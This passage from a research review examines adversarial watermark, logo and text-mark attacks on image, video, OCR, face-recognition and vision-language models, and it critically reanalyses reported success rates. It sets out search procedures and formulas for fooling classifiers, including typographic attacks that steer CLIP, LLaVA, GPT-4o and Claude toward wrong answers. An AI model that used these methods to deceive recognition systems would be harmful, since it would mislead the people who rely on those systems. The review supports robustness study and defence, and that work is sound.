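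Reinforcement learning succeeded on 90% to 99.5% of these videos, so a better search was possible. BHE might also beat random choice on a single logo, where a descent has three unknowns instead of 12. Jia and Cao compared BHE with plain basin hopping and with attacks that don't use watermarks, but not with random positions and opacities of the same logo.

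## How often did the attack succeed, and against what?

Jia and Cao ran their main test on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19, SqueezeNet, ResNet101 and InceptionV3. As watermarks, they used the logos of Berkeley, CMU, MIT, Cambridge and Stanford, the logos of the ACM Multimedia conference from 2016 to 2020, and text in red, green, blue, black and grey. All the attacks were untargeted. The classifiers date from 2012 to 2016, so the results don't describe the networks in use today.

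The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five classifiers and the five marks of each kind. Each cell shows the rate for plain basin hopping (BH) first, then the rate for basin hopping evolution (BHE).

| Size of the mark | University logos | Conference logos | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 96% / 97% | 81% / 85% | 79% / 81% |
| Second largest | 89% / 92% | 72% / 80% | 75% / 78% |
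| Third largest | 73% / 79% | 57% / 68% | 71% / 75% |
| Smallest | 61% / 69% | 47% / 60% | 66% / 70% |

The four logo sizes are scales of 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A square logo at these scales covers about 44%, 25%, 11% and 6% of the picture. The wider conference logos cover about 18%, 10%, 4% and 2.5% on average, and Jia and Cao attribute these logos' lower success rates to this smaller coverage.

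Text was sized by font size and logos by scale, so the text rows don't match the logo rows in area. The smaller drop from the largest text to the smallest therefore doesn't show that shrinking weakens text attacks less than logo attacks.

### The search and the size of the mark

BHE beat plain basin hopping in 57 of the 60 combinations of network, size and kind of mark. In the other three, all on VGG19, BHE tied once and was one point worse twice.

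BHE's gain over plain basin hopping was largest for small logos. It grew from 1 to 8 percentage points as the university logos shrank, and from 4 to 13 as the conference logos did. For text it was never more than 4 points. Plain basin hopping also failed more often with small logos, which left BHE more failures to fix. In proportion to those failures, BHE helped about as much with large logos as with small ones. With the smallest conference logos, it cut the failure rate from 53% to 40%, or by about a quarter, and with the largest ones from 19% to 15%, or by about a fifth. Across all the logo sizes, it removed between 21% and 29% of the failures (calculated from the table), and for text it removed 10% to 14%. Some of that help may have come from extra queries, which Jia and Cao don't report, rather than from the population of starting points.

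Size had a bigger effect than the search method. BHE's success rate was 28 points lower with the smallest university logos than with the largest, while its biggest gain over plain basin hopping at any size was less than half that. In seven of nine comparisons, plain basin hopping with a watermark one size larger succeeded more often than BHE with the smaller one. For example, with university logos, plain basin hopping succeeded on 73% of pictures at a scale of 1/3, while BHE succeeded on 69% at a scale of 1/4. The larger watermark is more conspicuous, however, because each step up in logo size roughly doubles the area covered.

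### Differences between the networks

Averaged over the four sizes, BHE had these success rates:

| Network | University logos | Conference logos | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| VGG19 | 82% | 72% | 76% |
| SqueezeNet | 84% | 75% | 81% |
| ResNet101 | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| InceptionV3 | 82% | 66.5% | 66% |

(Jia and Cao print 62% for conference logos on InceptionV3, but the four rates behind that average, 79%, 74%, 61% and 52%, come to 66.5%.)

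The largest university logos fooled each of the five networks on 96% to 98% of the pictures. The choice of network mattered more for small watermarks. The smallest conference logos fooled AlexNet on 69% of the pictures and InceptionV3 on 52%.

AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the two networks easiest to fool, are also the least accurate of the five on ordinary photographs. One possible reason is that a weak classifier often scores the right class only slightly above the others, so a small disturbance can change the label. Another possible reason is that, as with the face photographs, Jia and Cao kept pictures that the network already got wrong. If a network mislabels 25% of clean pictures and all of these count as successes, a reported rate of 60% means that the attack fooled it on only 35 of every 75 pictures it had got right, or 47%.

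Jia and Cao's own results suggest that pictures the network already got wrong didn't add much to the success rates, at least for ResNet101 and InceptionV3. In their tests of these two networks, an attack that changes a single pixel succeeded on only 5% of the pictures. Any picture misclassified from the start would count as a success for this attack too, so there can't have been more than about 5% of them, unless Jia and Cao used different pictures or counted differently for different attacks.

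### The comparison with other attacks

Jia and Cao compared three of their watermarks with four other black-box attacks, which they ran at the default settings of Foolbox, a software library for testing classifiers. The watermarks' success rates are averages over several sizes.

| Attack | ResNet101 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial attack | 52% | 58% |
| Boundary attack | 37% | 48% |
| Single-pixel attack | 5% | 5% |
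| Pointwise attack | 7% | not given |
| Stanford logo | 88% | 87% |
| 2017 conference logo | 75% | 72% |
| Blue text | 73% | 67% |

They conclude that their method succeeds more often than the others. The numbers support this only for the settings used, and those settings differ too much to rank the methods.

The boundary attack starts from a picture that the network already mislabels and only shrinks the change, so every completed run ends with a wrong label. A run can count as a failure only if the remaining change is larger than some limit. Jia and Cao don't state that limit, so it's unclear what the 37% means. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which presents another attack that uses only labels, plots the boundary attack's success rate against the permitted distance from the original, with separate curves for budgets of 1,000 to 50,000 queries. It gives both the query budget and the distance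 limit when it reports the main success rates for its own attack. For example, that attack succeeded 11.0% of the time against a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with 50,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.3. A looser limit would raise that rate even if the attack stayed the same.

The pointwise attack has a similar problem. It also starts from a mislabelled picture, then restores the original pixel values one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. Both attacks are also decision-based, while the watermark search uses the probability of the correct class.

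The single-pixel attack is allowed to change only one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. The smallest square logo covers 3,136 pixels and the largest more than 22,000. The difference between the success rates, 5% for one pixel and 88% for a logo, mostly reflects how much of the picture each attack can alter.

The spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the picture, is a better comparison. It also searches over just three numbers, an angle and two distances, and its changes don't look like noise. But its success rate depends on the permitted range of angles and shifts, just as the logo attack's depends on the logo's size. On ResNet101, the spatial attack succeeded 52% of the time, not far below BHE's rates with the smallest marks, which were 58% for conference logos and 66% for university logos and text. On InceptionV3, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 52% for BHE with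 the smallest conference logos.

The three watermarks in the comparison also succeeded more often than average. Stanford's logo reached 88% on ResNet101, while the five university logos together reached 82%. If the comparison used the same four sizes, the other four logos averaged about 80%. The 2017 conference logo and the blue text also beat the averages for their groups on both networks. Jia and Cao don't explain how they chose the three watermarks.

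Four other tests would have said more about the method:

- the same logos at random positions and opacities
- every attack with the same limit on queries
- targeted attacks
- networks with newer designs

The random test is the most important of these because it would separate the effect of the logo from the effect of the search. Researchers who later used the attack as a baseline supplied parts of the other three.

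### A rerun on newer image classifiers

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the watermark attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, one from each class. The classifiers were ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet101, and two newer designs, ViT-B and Mixer-B, which split the picture into small squares before processing it. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which learns which squares to combine, while Mixer-B combines them with simpler layers.

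Every attack could use up to 10,000 queries. The networks returned only labels, which made the test harder than the one in 2020. To run a score-based attack, Chen and colleagues converted each label into artificial scores, giving roughly 0.9 to the predicted class and spreading the remaining 0.1 over all the classes.

| Network | Area of the logo | Success rate | Average queries, all pictures | Average queries, successes only |
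|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.05% | 44.7% | 5,913 | about 860 |
| ViT-B | 14.06% | 30.6% | 7,288 | about 1,140 |
| Mixer-B | 15.08% | 40.7% | 6,206 | about 680 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every failed attack used all 10,000 queries.

These rates are far below those in the 2020 paper, where logos covering 10% to 11% of the picture fooled ResNet101 on 76% to 78% of pictures. An obvious reason is that the artificial scores change only when the label does, so the search can't tell whether a smaller change is bringing it closer to fooling the classifier.

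Missing scores alone don't explain all the failures. Random sampling needs no scores, and 10,000 random settings would have a 95% chance of including a working one if only 0.03% of all settings worked. So for more than half of the pictures, either almost no setting of the logo could fool ResNet-152, or the search kept trying nearly the same settings. The second explanation is plausible if the jumps were as small as Jia and Cao's step size allows. Counting the distinct positions tried on each picture would show which explanation is right.

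ViT-B was the hardest to fool, even though the logos used on it were larger than those used on ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting the picture into separate squares limits the effect of a disturbance in one region. Their own attack, which pastes a rectangle from another photograph onto the picture, also needed more area on ViT-B (13.8% on average) than on ResNet-152 (10.0%).

That attack succeeded on every picture, but the comparison with watermarks was uneven. Chen and colleagues fixed the logo's area at roughly the average area their own rectangles needed, so the logo stayed the same size on every picture while the rectangles could be larger on harder ones. The rectangles were also opaque.

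Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the blank-patch control that Jia and Cao left out. They replaced the piece of photograph with a plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink rectangle and repeated the untargeted attack on ResNet-152. It succeeded on 99.9% to 100% of the pictures, with about 1,300 to 1,400 queries and an average area of 13.5% to 15.3%. The success rate is no surprise, because the rectangles could start out covering most of the picture and shrink from there. But if a blank rectangle covering about 15% of the picture is often enough, then the high success rates of university logos that cover 25% or 44% don't require anything special about the logos. Opacity complicates the comparison, since a watermark lets some of the host image through.

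Chen and colleagues also tried the watermark attack on face verification, aiming to make a network treat two photographs of the same person as different people. It succeeded on 5% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the network and the dataset.

### Two reruns on the same video classifiers

Cao et al. and Tang et al., two teams with members in common, both ran the watermark attack on UCF-101 videos against the same two classifiers. Both used the attack's default settings, the same query limit and 100 randomly selected videos that the classifier had labelled correctly. They list identical accuracies for the classifiers, so they probably attacked the same trained networks, but their results differ considerably. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate and the average number of queries.

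| Videos and classifier | Cao and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 46%, 182 | 69%, 671 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 48%, 572 | 56%, 933 |

The success rate was higher in the later tests on both classifiers, and the 23-point gap on C3D is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 videos. The size of the watermark may explain part of the difference. On C3D, the watermark covered 4.4% of the frame in the earlier paper and 5.4% in the later one. On I3D, it covered about 4.7% in both, and the success rate rose by only 8 points. Neither paper explains the change. Rerunning this attack can evidently change the success rate by 20 points or more, even when the published settings match.

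Tang and colleagues also ran several other attacks with the same query limit, and the watermark attack had the lowest untargeted success rate in six of their eight tests. One of the other attacks, Sparse-RS, searches at random for the position and colours of a small patch. On UCF-101 with I3D, Sparse-RS and the watermark both averaged about 930 queries and covered just under 5% of the frame, but Sparse-RS succeeded on 88% of the videos and the watermark on 56%. Sparse-RS uses an opaque patch and can recolour it to suit the classifier, so the gap roughly measures how much success the attacker loses by using an unaltered, semi-transparent logo. Tang and colleagues point out that viewers would notice a patch of random colours at once.

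The watermark almost always failed in targeted attacks. Tang and colleagues' attack, which could choose among different logos, sizes and painted styles, succeeded 5% to 14% of the time. When it could also change individual pixels inside the logo, it succeeded 33% to 76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues, who recolour the inside of a logo and keep only its outline, report a targeted success rate of about 64% on pairs of ordinary and infrared pictures.

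## How has the idea been applied to text recognition, faces and hidden watermarks?

An attacker using a logo with a fixed design can adjust only its position and opacity. Most later attacks relax that restriction. Some also change the pixels inside the mark, and others make the mark invisible to people. Either change gives the attacker more freedom but weakens the argument that viewers will take the mark for an ordinary one.

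### Text recognition

Optical character recognition (OCR) programs turn pictures of text, such as number plates and financial documents, into text that a computer can process. In *FAWA* (Fast Adversarial Watermark Attack), Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) describe a white-box attack that makes an OCR program read a specific wrong word.

Noise is hard to hide on a document because a white page, unlike a photograph, has no texture to mask small changes. Modern OCR programs also read a line as a whole and use neighbouring letters as context, so an attack on one letter has to alter its neighbours too, which adds more noise. Text is usually too dense to leave room for an opaque patch. A pale watermark across the text avoids these problems because readers are used to seeing one behind the words.

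The attack has four steps, the last of them optional:

1. Run an ordinary noise attack on the page and find the largest area that it changes.
2. Lay a grey watermark over that area, leaving the letters themselves uncovered.
3. Adjust the pixels inside the watermark until the program reads the target text.
4. Replace the grey with a colour.

In the gradient-based version of step 3, each round applies

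new page = page + step × M × g / ||g||

where g is a running total of the directions that make the target text more likely. M is 1 inside the watermark and 0 outside it, so the rest of the page stays clean. No pixel can move more than 51 of the 255 brightness levels from its value in the plain watermark.

The colour step exploits the way OCR programs convert colour to grey before reading:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

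The attacker fixes red at 255 and blue at 0, then solves for green. The initial watermark's grey level of about 174 becomes an orange with green at about 166. The program still receives the same grey, but people can read black letters more easily on the orange.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on Calamari-OCR, an open-source program that read all their clean test images correctly. It succeeded on every image, as did the same attacks without a watermark, but the watermark reduced the size of the change and the number of rounds. For single letters, the average squared change per pixel fell by 60% and the number of rounds by 78%. For whole words, they fell by 56% and 50%.

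The figures for the size of the change evidently leave out the watermark. The initial watermark darkens a white pixel by about 81 levels, or roughly 6,600 when squared. Covering 1% of the image would therefore add 66 to the average squared change, yet the gradient-based watermark attacks on single letters all scored below 13. Adding a watermark reduces the further change needed to produce the chosen misreading, but the image as a whole changes more than it would without one.

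Much of that reduction comes from the grey background. In one example, a plain grey background with no watermark shape cut the necessary change by 72% compared with a white one, because the letters had less contrast.

An attacker who will accept any error may not need step 3. The plain watermark cut accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% for four of the five fonts, and to 7% for Courier, which has the thinnest letters. In 65% of the Courier errors, the program's reading was shorter than the true text, so it was often dropping letters.

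Placement still matters if the attacker wants a particular misreading. When the researchers moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the target letter, the attack succeeded on 83% of the Courier images and 36% to 45% of the others. The attack can sometimes change how a letter is read by altering only its neighbours, but this required far larger changes.

To demonstrate the attack on a film review, Chen and colleagues spread watermarks evenly over the paragraph and left some of them unaltered. This makes the page look more like an ordinary watermarked document, and the position of a mark no longer reveals which words the attack changed. They argue that readers naturally ignore watermarks, but they don't report testing this with readers.

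### Faces

Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. Zhu, Xia and Shao, in *Supplementary Materials for Guided Adversarial Watermarks for Physical Attacks on Face Recognition*, test an attack that increases this distance for photographs of the same person. In their examples, with a threshold of 0.8, the attack raised distances of 0.39 and 0.48 to about 1.0 or more.

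The attack uses Eigen-CAM, a heat map of the areas that dominate the activity in one layer of the network, to position the logo, and then alters the logo's pixels. Drawing the map requires access to the network's internal values, which Jia and Cao's black-box attack doesn't need.

The table gives results on LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, with the Berkeley logo at half opacity (α = 0.5). Each cell shows accuracy under attack, then the attack success rate. All four models use the ResNet-50 architecture, and each is named after its training objective.

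| Model | Accuracy before | Scale 2/5 | Scale 1/3 | Scale 1/4 | Scale 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss | 96.39% | 60.53% / 76% | 66.05% / 65% | 71.62% / 53% | 86.25% / 23% |
| CosFace | 99.73% | 82.08% / 35% | 86.51% / 26% | 89.22% / 21% | 99.48% / 1% |
| ArcFace | 96.07% | 61.22% / 75% | 66.96% / 62% | 72.23% / 51% | 85.68% / 23% |
| SphereFace | 97.27% | 63.82% / 71% | 69.90% / 58% | 78.62% / 40% | 89.48% / 17% |

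Accuracy understates the attack's effect because half the pairs in LFW's standard test don't match, and an attack that only makes photographs look less alike can't turn those into matches. Even if it made the model reject every matching pair, accuracy would fall only to about 50%. The success rates fit this explanation, since at a scale of 1/4 they are roughly twice the loss in accuracy for both center loss and CosFace.

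Among small logos, size has a large effect on the success rate. Reducing the scale from 1/4 to 1/5 cut the rate by more than half on all four models, and almost to zero on CosFace. If the scale means the same as in the 2020 paper, this shrinks a square logo from about 6% of the picture to 4%.

On some models, much of the attack's success also depends on altering the logo's pixels. At a scale of 1/4, Zhu and colleagues normally let the attack change these pixels by up to 64 levels. With a limit of 8 levels, which leaves the logo nearly unaltered and makes the attack rely mainly on placement, the success rate fell from 53% to 37% on the center-loss model and from 21% to 3% on CosFace. Shifting the colours by up to 64 levels also makes the logo less likely to pass as the university's own.

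The heat maps changed in no consistent way after the attack. Zhu and colleagues speculate that the networks may take their key features from the logo, or from less important areas, instead of the face. All these results come from digital photographs, so they don't show how a printed logo would perform in front of a camera.

### Comments and logos on video

The scrolling-comment attack on video classifiers by Chen and colleagues (a different team from FAWA's) is closer to the 2020 idea, because it keeps the text fixed and searches only for positions and opacities. The attack uses an image-captioning program's description of the first frame as the comment. The words move one pixel to the left with each frame, like scrolling comments on video sites.

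In tuning tests on one classifier, two comments fooled it on 68% of the videos, four on 79% and six on 73%. Six comments are harder to place without overlap, which counts as a failure.

They also ran a similar search with a plain white square, which provides some of the control missing from the 2020 paper. The square fooled the three classifiers on 73% to 100% of the videos, so fooling these networks doesn't require text. The comments fooled them on 90% to 99.5%, doing better than the square in four of six tests and worse by one point in the other two. The comments also covered less of the video, 5% to 8% compared with 12% to 17% for the square. The researchers attribute the comments' advantage to thin lines of text touching more of the scene than a compact square does.

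The logo attack by Cao and colleagues alters the logo's appearance to make targeted errors possible. It starts with small images of random colours and changes them until the video classifier assigns them the class the attacker wants. The attack sets no limit on these changes because the images don't need to look natural. It then repaints a real logo in the colours and textures of one of the images. Adding this logo to the video is meant to make the classifier more likely to choose the attacker's class.

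In Tang and colleagues' later version, repainting the logo was rarely enough to cause a targeted error, and most successes came only after the attack also changed individual pixels inside the logo. Repainting also restricts the choice of logo. Cao and colleagues discarded logos with transparent areas or a lot of white because the new style leaves irregular colours there. The repainted logo may look harmless to a viewer, but it can't serve as a mark of ownership because it belongs to no real company.

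### Hidden watermarks

Software can also blend a second picture into an image so faintly that people are unlikely to see it. *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2020), later published as *AdvEWM* (2024), uses this technique as an attack.

They use the discrete wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). The attack changes the host image's parts as follows:

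new coarse part = coarse part + s × watermark's coarse part

new detail part = detail part − s × watermark's coarse part

It then reverses the transform to get an ordinary picture. The strength s is 0.02 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.01 for blue. These proportions roughly follow the eye's sensitivity to each colour and are meant to keep the overall brightness balanced. However, they make the mark strongest in green, the colour people see best.

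The search is close to random sampling. For each host image, the program draws 100 random pictures from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set and embeds them one after another, each at most twice, until the label changes. The host images came from the same test set, so a picture of a frog might contain a faint image of a truck.

This changed the label on an average of 95.47% of images across eight networks, from 89.77% on VGG19 to 98.71% on EfficientNetB0. Each image gets up to 100 watermarks, so a single watermark doesn't have to work often. If each one independently had a 3% chance of changing the label, at least one of 100 would work about 95% of the time.

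Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with random-noise watermarks and report an average success rate of 88.82%. (The printed total for one network, DenseNet121, doesn't match its results by class. Using the class results gives an overall average of 90.0%.) Recognisable pictures added only five or six percentage points, so most of the effect came from disturbing the host image, regardless of what the watermark showed. Both kinds of watermark were less effective on a vision transformer, with success rates of 66.66% for real pictures and 53.27% for noise.

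In *BHI*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2023) combine an embedded invisible watermark with an improved form of basin hopping. They use the same family of search methods as the 2020 paper, but without its visible mark.

A hidden mark is stealthy only if people can't see it, so it should be tested with the side-by-side comparison used for invisible patches. Unlike a visible logo, it has no innocent explanation if people notice it. Xiang and colleagues call their marks almost invisible and show examples, but they don't measure visibility. Their host images are also only 32 × 32 pixels, too small for people to judge fine detail well. In practice, hidden watermarks of this kind are a type of noise attack, and their success rates mean little without a measure of how much they change the picture.

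A hidden watermark can also contribute to an attack. *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition* describes a case in which the watermark and a small perturbation each have little effect on recognition alone but can severely impair it together. A system that watermarks incoming photographs for security could therefore complete an attack by adding its watermark to a photograph that an attacker has already perturbed.

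### Protecting photographs from recognition

Jia and Cao's idea is to mark photographs so that they mislead unwanted recognition programs. The marks can only hinder automatic collection that sorts or selects pictures by what they show, because a wrong label doesn't stop a program from downloading a picture.

Zhu and colleagues likewise present the larger distance between faces as privacy protection. *Double Privacy Guard* (2024) adds traceability by embedding a watermark specific to each person. The watermark is meant to fool unauthorised face recognition, while authorised parties can still extract it and verify the person's identity.

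A person who wants to stay unrecognised needs a higher success rate than someone trying to get one banned picture past a filter, because the method has to work on every photograph. At a success rate of 53% per photograph, the chance that ten photographs all go unrecognised is about 0.2%, if the results are independent. Even at a success rate of 95%, the chance is only 60%.

The owner also has to protect the photograph before knowing which network will process it. The published success rates mostly don't measure this, because the researchers ran the attack separately on each network. Xiang and colleagues' 66.66% on the vision transformer, for example, comes from attacking that network directly. The rate would probably be lower for a picture prepared for ResNet-50 and then classified by a vision transformer.

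The face results give some reason to doubt that protection carries over from one model to another. ResNet-50 models trained with different objectives differed greatly in how easily the attack fooled them. The most effective logo also differed, so an owner with only one logo can't have the best one for every model. Berkeley's logo was the most effective of three on the center-loss model, with a success rate of 53% compared with 37% for MIT's, but the least effective on ArcFace, with 51% compared with 55% for MIT's.

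A photograph that escapes recognition now may also be recognised years later, because whoever collected it can run a newer network on it and the owner can't change the copies already taken. A useful test would be to prepare photographs using one group of networks and measure the share that still escape recognition by networks released afterwards.

FAWA can also be used protectively, and a company that runs its own OCR program avoids this uncertainty because it knows which program will read the page and can adjust a stamp for it. Stamps such as "urgent" or "confidential" can make OCR misread a document. When Chen, Sun and Xu ran their attack with the correct text as the target, accuracy returned to 100% for all five fonts after an average of one to five rounds.

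### Visible marks that resist removal

Other researchers use adversarial methods to protect visible watermarks from removal. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Active Defense Method Based on Recoverable Adversarial Watermarks* that visible watermarks follow fixed embedding rules, which helps neural networks remove them. They add adversarial noise that makes removal networks fail.

Wang and colleagues' method also makes the damage from a well-placed mark reversible. It copies the important regions that the watermark covers and hides the copy as secret data in the unmarked part of the image. An authorised user can extract the data and restore the photograph, while everyone else sees the mark. Wang and colleagues report that the method effectively attacks watermark-removal networks and keeps the host image recoverable.

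The earlier "vaccine" by Liu and colleagues adds noise to the host image before the watermark is applied. An owner may use different watermarks on the same photograph, and calculating new noise for each one would take a lot of computation, so they designed the noise to work with any watermark. This doesn't ensure that it works against every removal network, which matters more to an owner who can't predict what software a thief will use.

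*Beyond Invisibility* (2025) places the visible watermark over a region of the picture that is hard to reconstruct. This may depend less on the removal software than adding noise does. Noise works by exploiting a weakness in a removal network, which a better network may not have, but content that the rest of the picture gives few clues about is harder for any network to guess. However, such a region may well contain the subject, which the photographer wanted people to see.

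## Do logos and text marks fool vision-language models?

Logos and text fool vision-language models, and sometimes even marks far smaller than the logos in the 2020 attack are enough. These models learn from pictures paired with text, mostly web pictures and their captions. They learn to recognize words and brands as well as objects, so a familiar logo can count as evidence for a wrong answer.

### What captions teach

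CLIP, the OpenAI model behind much of this research, turns a picture into one list of numbers and a piece of text into another list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more alike, and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the program calculates

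score for label k = f(x) · g(p_k)

Here f(x) is the list for picture x and g(p_k) is the list for sentence p_k, both scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model predicts the label with the highest score, and the user can choose any set of labels after training.

If a shop's picture shows a mug with "Acme Coffee" printed on it, and the caption is "Acme Coffee mug", a vision-language model can match the two by reading the print, without learning anything about mugs. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for such captions in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About half of the pictures contain text, and in 61% of those, at least one word of the text also appears in the caption.

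Lin and colleagues then painted over the text in the pictures. The average score for how well a picture matched its caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas matching the text layout of other pictures, the score fell only to 0.326, so losing part of the picture explains about a quarter of the fall and losing the text explains the rest. The collection favours this result, because LAION's compilers had used CLIP's scores to decide which pairs to keep. But the team also trained new models on different selections of the data. Models trained on captions that repeat the visible text were good at spotting text but had lost most of their ability to match pictures to text in other tasks.

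This matters beyond CLIP because many chat models that accept pictures process them with a CLIP network, as *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) points out. Even a logo without letters may affect a model as a word does. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) reports that models shown purely symbolic logos frequently output text that isn't in the picture.

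### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack adds readable, misleading words to an image. It succeeds if the model's answer matches the words instead of the object.

The name comes from OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a 2021 post about units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. One unit responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows another OpenAI example, an apple that CLIP labeled an iPod because of a handwritten paper note that read "iPod".

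In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stood next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. For comparison, they made a version of each photo with the word painted over in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Occlusion can't explain this drop, since the note was there in both versions.

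The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the word had steered the model toward the wrong one. Three versions of LLaVA, an open chat model, use this CLIP network to process pictures. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters were right about 58% of the time, and the one with 34 billion was right 85% of the time. A larger language model can apparently correct some of the error. GPT-4o fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%.

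### Searching the web for a mark

Words that name the wrong class are easy to anticipate. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, look for logos and text that push a model towards a class without naming it. Their search has three stages:

1. Retrieve candidates. CLIP picks out pictures that match descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic" from CC12M, a collection of web pictures with captions. The researchers keep the best-matching 1% and sort them into text, graphics with text and graphics without text. They remove any text that exactly matches a class name. This leaves about 87,000 marks.
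2. Rank the candidates. They paste each mark at random places on pictures from other classes. A mark's score is the share of these pictures that the model assigns to the target class.
3. Position the best ones. They try the top marks at a set of locations and keep the location with the highest success rate.

Random placement in the second stage greatly reduces the number of evaluations. With ten test pictures, ranking 87,000 marks takes 870,000 evaluations, while trying each mark at nine locations would take 7.8 million. Both totals are far above what the 2020 search would need for one picture, but the attacker ranks the marks only once per target class and can then reuse the chosen mark. Ten pictures per class were enough for a stable estimate.

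Some of the marks are obviously related to their class. "Retirement" pushed faces towards "senior", and red-and-white designs pushed pictures towards "Japan". Others are odder, such as "BING" and basketball team logos for "Boeing". Marks, especially text, worked best at the top middle of the picture. Qraitem and colleagues suggest this is because web pictures often have headlines and labels there. If so, the best position depends on where marks usually appear as well as on where the object is, which would help an attacker who wants the mark to look innocent.

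### Scoring that discounts occlusion

Occlusion is a particular problem in tasks with two classes, such as smiling and frowning, because any error there produces the label the attacker wants. Qraitem and colleagues therefore blank out the area under the mark and run the model again. They keep a picture only if the model still gets it right with that area blank. The success rate is

(pictures that get the target label with the mark) / (pictures that get the right label with the area blank)

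where the top line counts only pictures that also appear in the bottom line.

Suppose they attack 100 pictures. Blanking the area causes an error on 20 of them, and the mark produces the target label on 18 of those 20 and on 40 of the other 80. Ordinary scoring would give a success rate of 58%. The stricter scoring excludes the 20 pictures and gives 40 out of 80, or 50%.

This scoring excludes every picture on which covering the area is enough to cause the error, but it doesn't remove every effect of occlusion. A mark may still succeed only because it also hides part of the object, which lowers the score for the right class. Recording that score with the area blank, as well as the predicted label, would show how often this happens.

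### How well the marks worked

Qraitem and colleagues tested recognition of gender, age, smiling, aircraft and country. Attacks using a single mark succeeded up to 90% of the time. Text worked best, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Tasks about people were easier to attack than recognising aircraft or countries. SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately harder to fool than CLIP.

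The marks in the main tests were fully opaque and a tenth of the size of the picture. If that means a tenth of the width and height, a square mark covers 1% of the picture, compared with 6% for the smallest square logos in the 2020 tests. Every kind of mark succeeded less often as the researchers shrank it to a fortieth of the picture's size or lowered its opacity to 10%. The decline was smallest for text and largest for graphics without text, so the researchers' claim that the attack is effective even with small or transparent marks is best supported for text.

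Combining text with a graphic raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100% in some tests. The two marks may reinforce each other, as Qraitem and colleagues conclude, but a pair also gives the attacker two chances to find a mark the model responds to. Comparing the pair with two pieces of text would help separate these effects.

Marks found with one model also worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%. The success rate dropped most when the second model was SigLIP. An attacker could therefore do the whole search on a freely available model and send the target only the final picture. The marks probably transfer because models trained on similar web pictures learn similar associations with brands and words. This reason doesn't apply to a position tuned to one classifier's weak spot.

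### Redrawing the inside of a logo

Jia and Cao's attack adjusts the mark's position and opacity without changing its design. Web Artifact Attacks mostly changes which mark the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues' LoSA (Logo-guided Semantic Attack) keeps the outline of a given logo and redraws its interior.

The attack has to work on two pictures of the same scene, one from an ordinary camera and one from an infrared camera. A separate CLIP model classifies each, and both must give the label that the attacker chose. Particle swarm search sets 20 numbers from the models' output scores alone:

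- three for horizontal position, vertical position and size
- nine for the pattern inside the outline
- two for how the colours mix
- six for the two colours themselves

One of the pattern numbers sets how strongly the colours follow the logo's edge, and the other eight add smooth variations across the interior. A small network, fixed in advance, estimates how the colours would appear in infrared.

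For each model, the search measures the target label's lead over its strongest rival,

Δ = (target score − highest other score) / (standard deviation of all scores)

A positive Δ means that the model gives the target label. The search turns each lead into a loss, ℓ = log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and minimises

larger ℓ + 0.25 × smaller ℓ + 0.25 × |Δ_visible − Δ_infrared|

If the lead is 1 in the visible picture and −0.5 in the infrared one, the total is 1.43. Raising the infrared lead to 0 reduces the total to 1.02. Raising the visible lead to 1.5 instead increases the total to 1.52, because the gap between the models widens. The formula therefore directs the search to the model that is harder to fool. Unlike the 2020 objective, it also tracks the label itself.

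The table gives the share of picture pairs on which both models gave the target label.

| Pictures | LoSA | Best of the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RGBDT500 | 44.67% | 2.67% |
| LasHeR | 71.00% | 9.00% |
| COCO | 29.09% | 3.03% |
| CrowdHuman | 90.00% | 10.00% |

Zhang and colleagues adapted three of the four other attacks from methods for fooling object detectors, and the fourth was a random patch. The gap is too large to dismiss, but these methods were not designed for classification.

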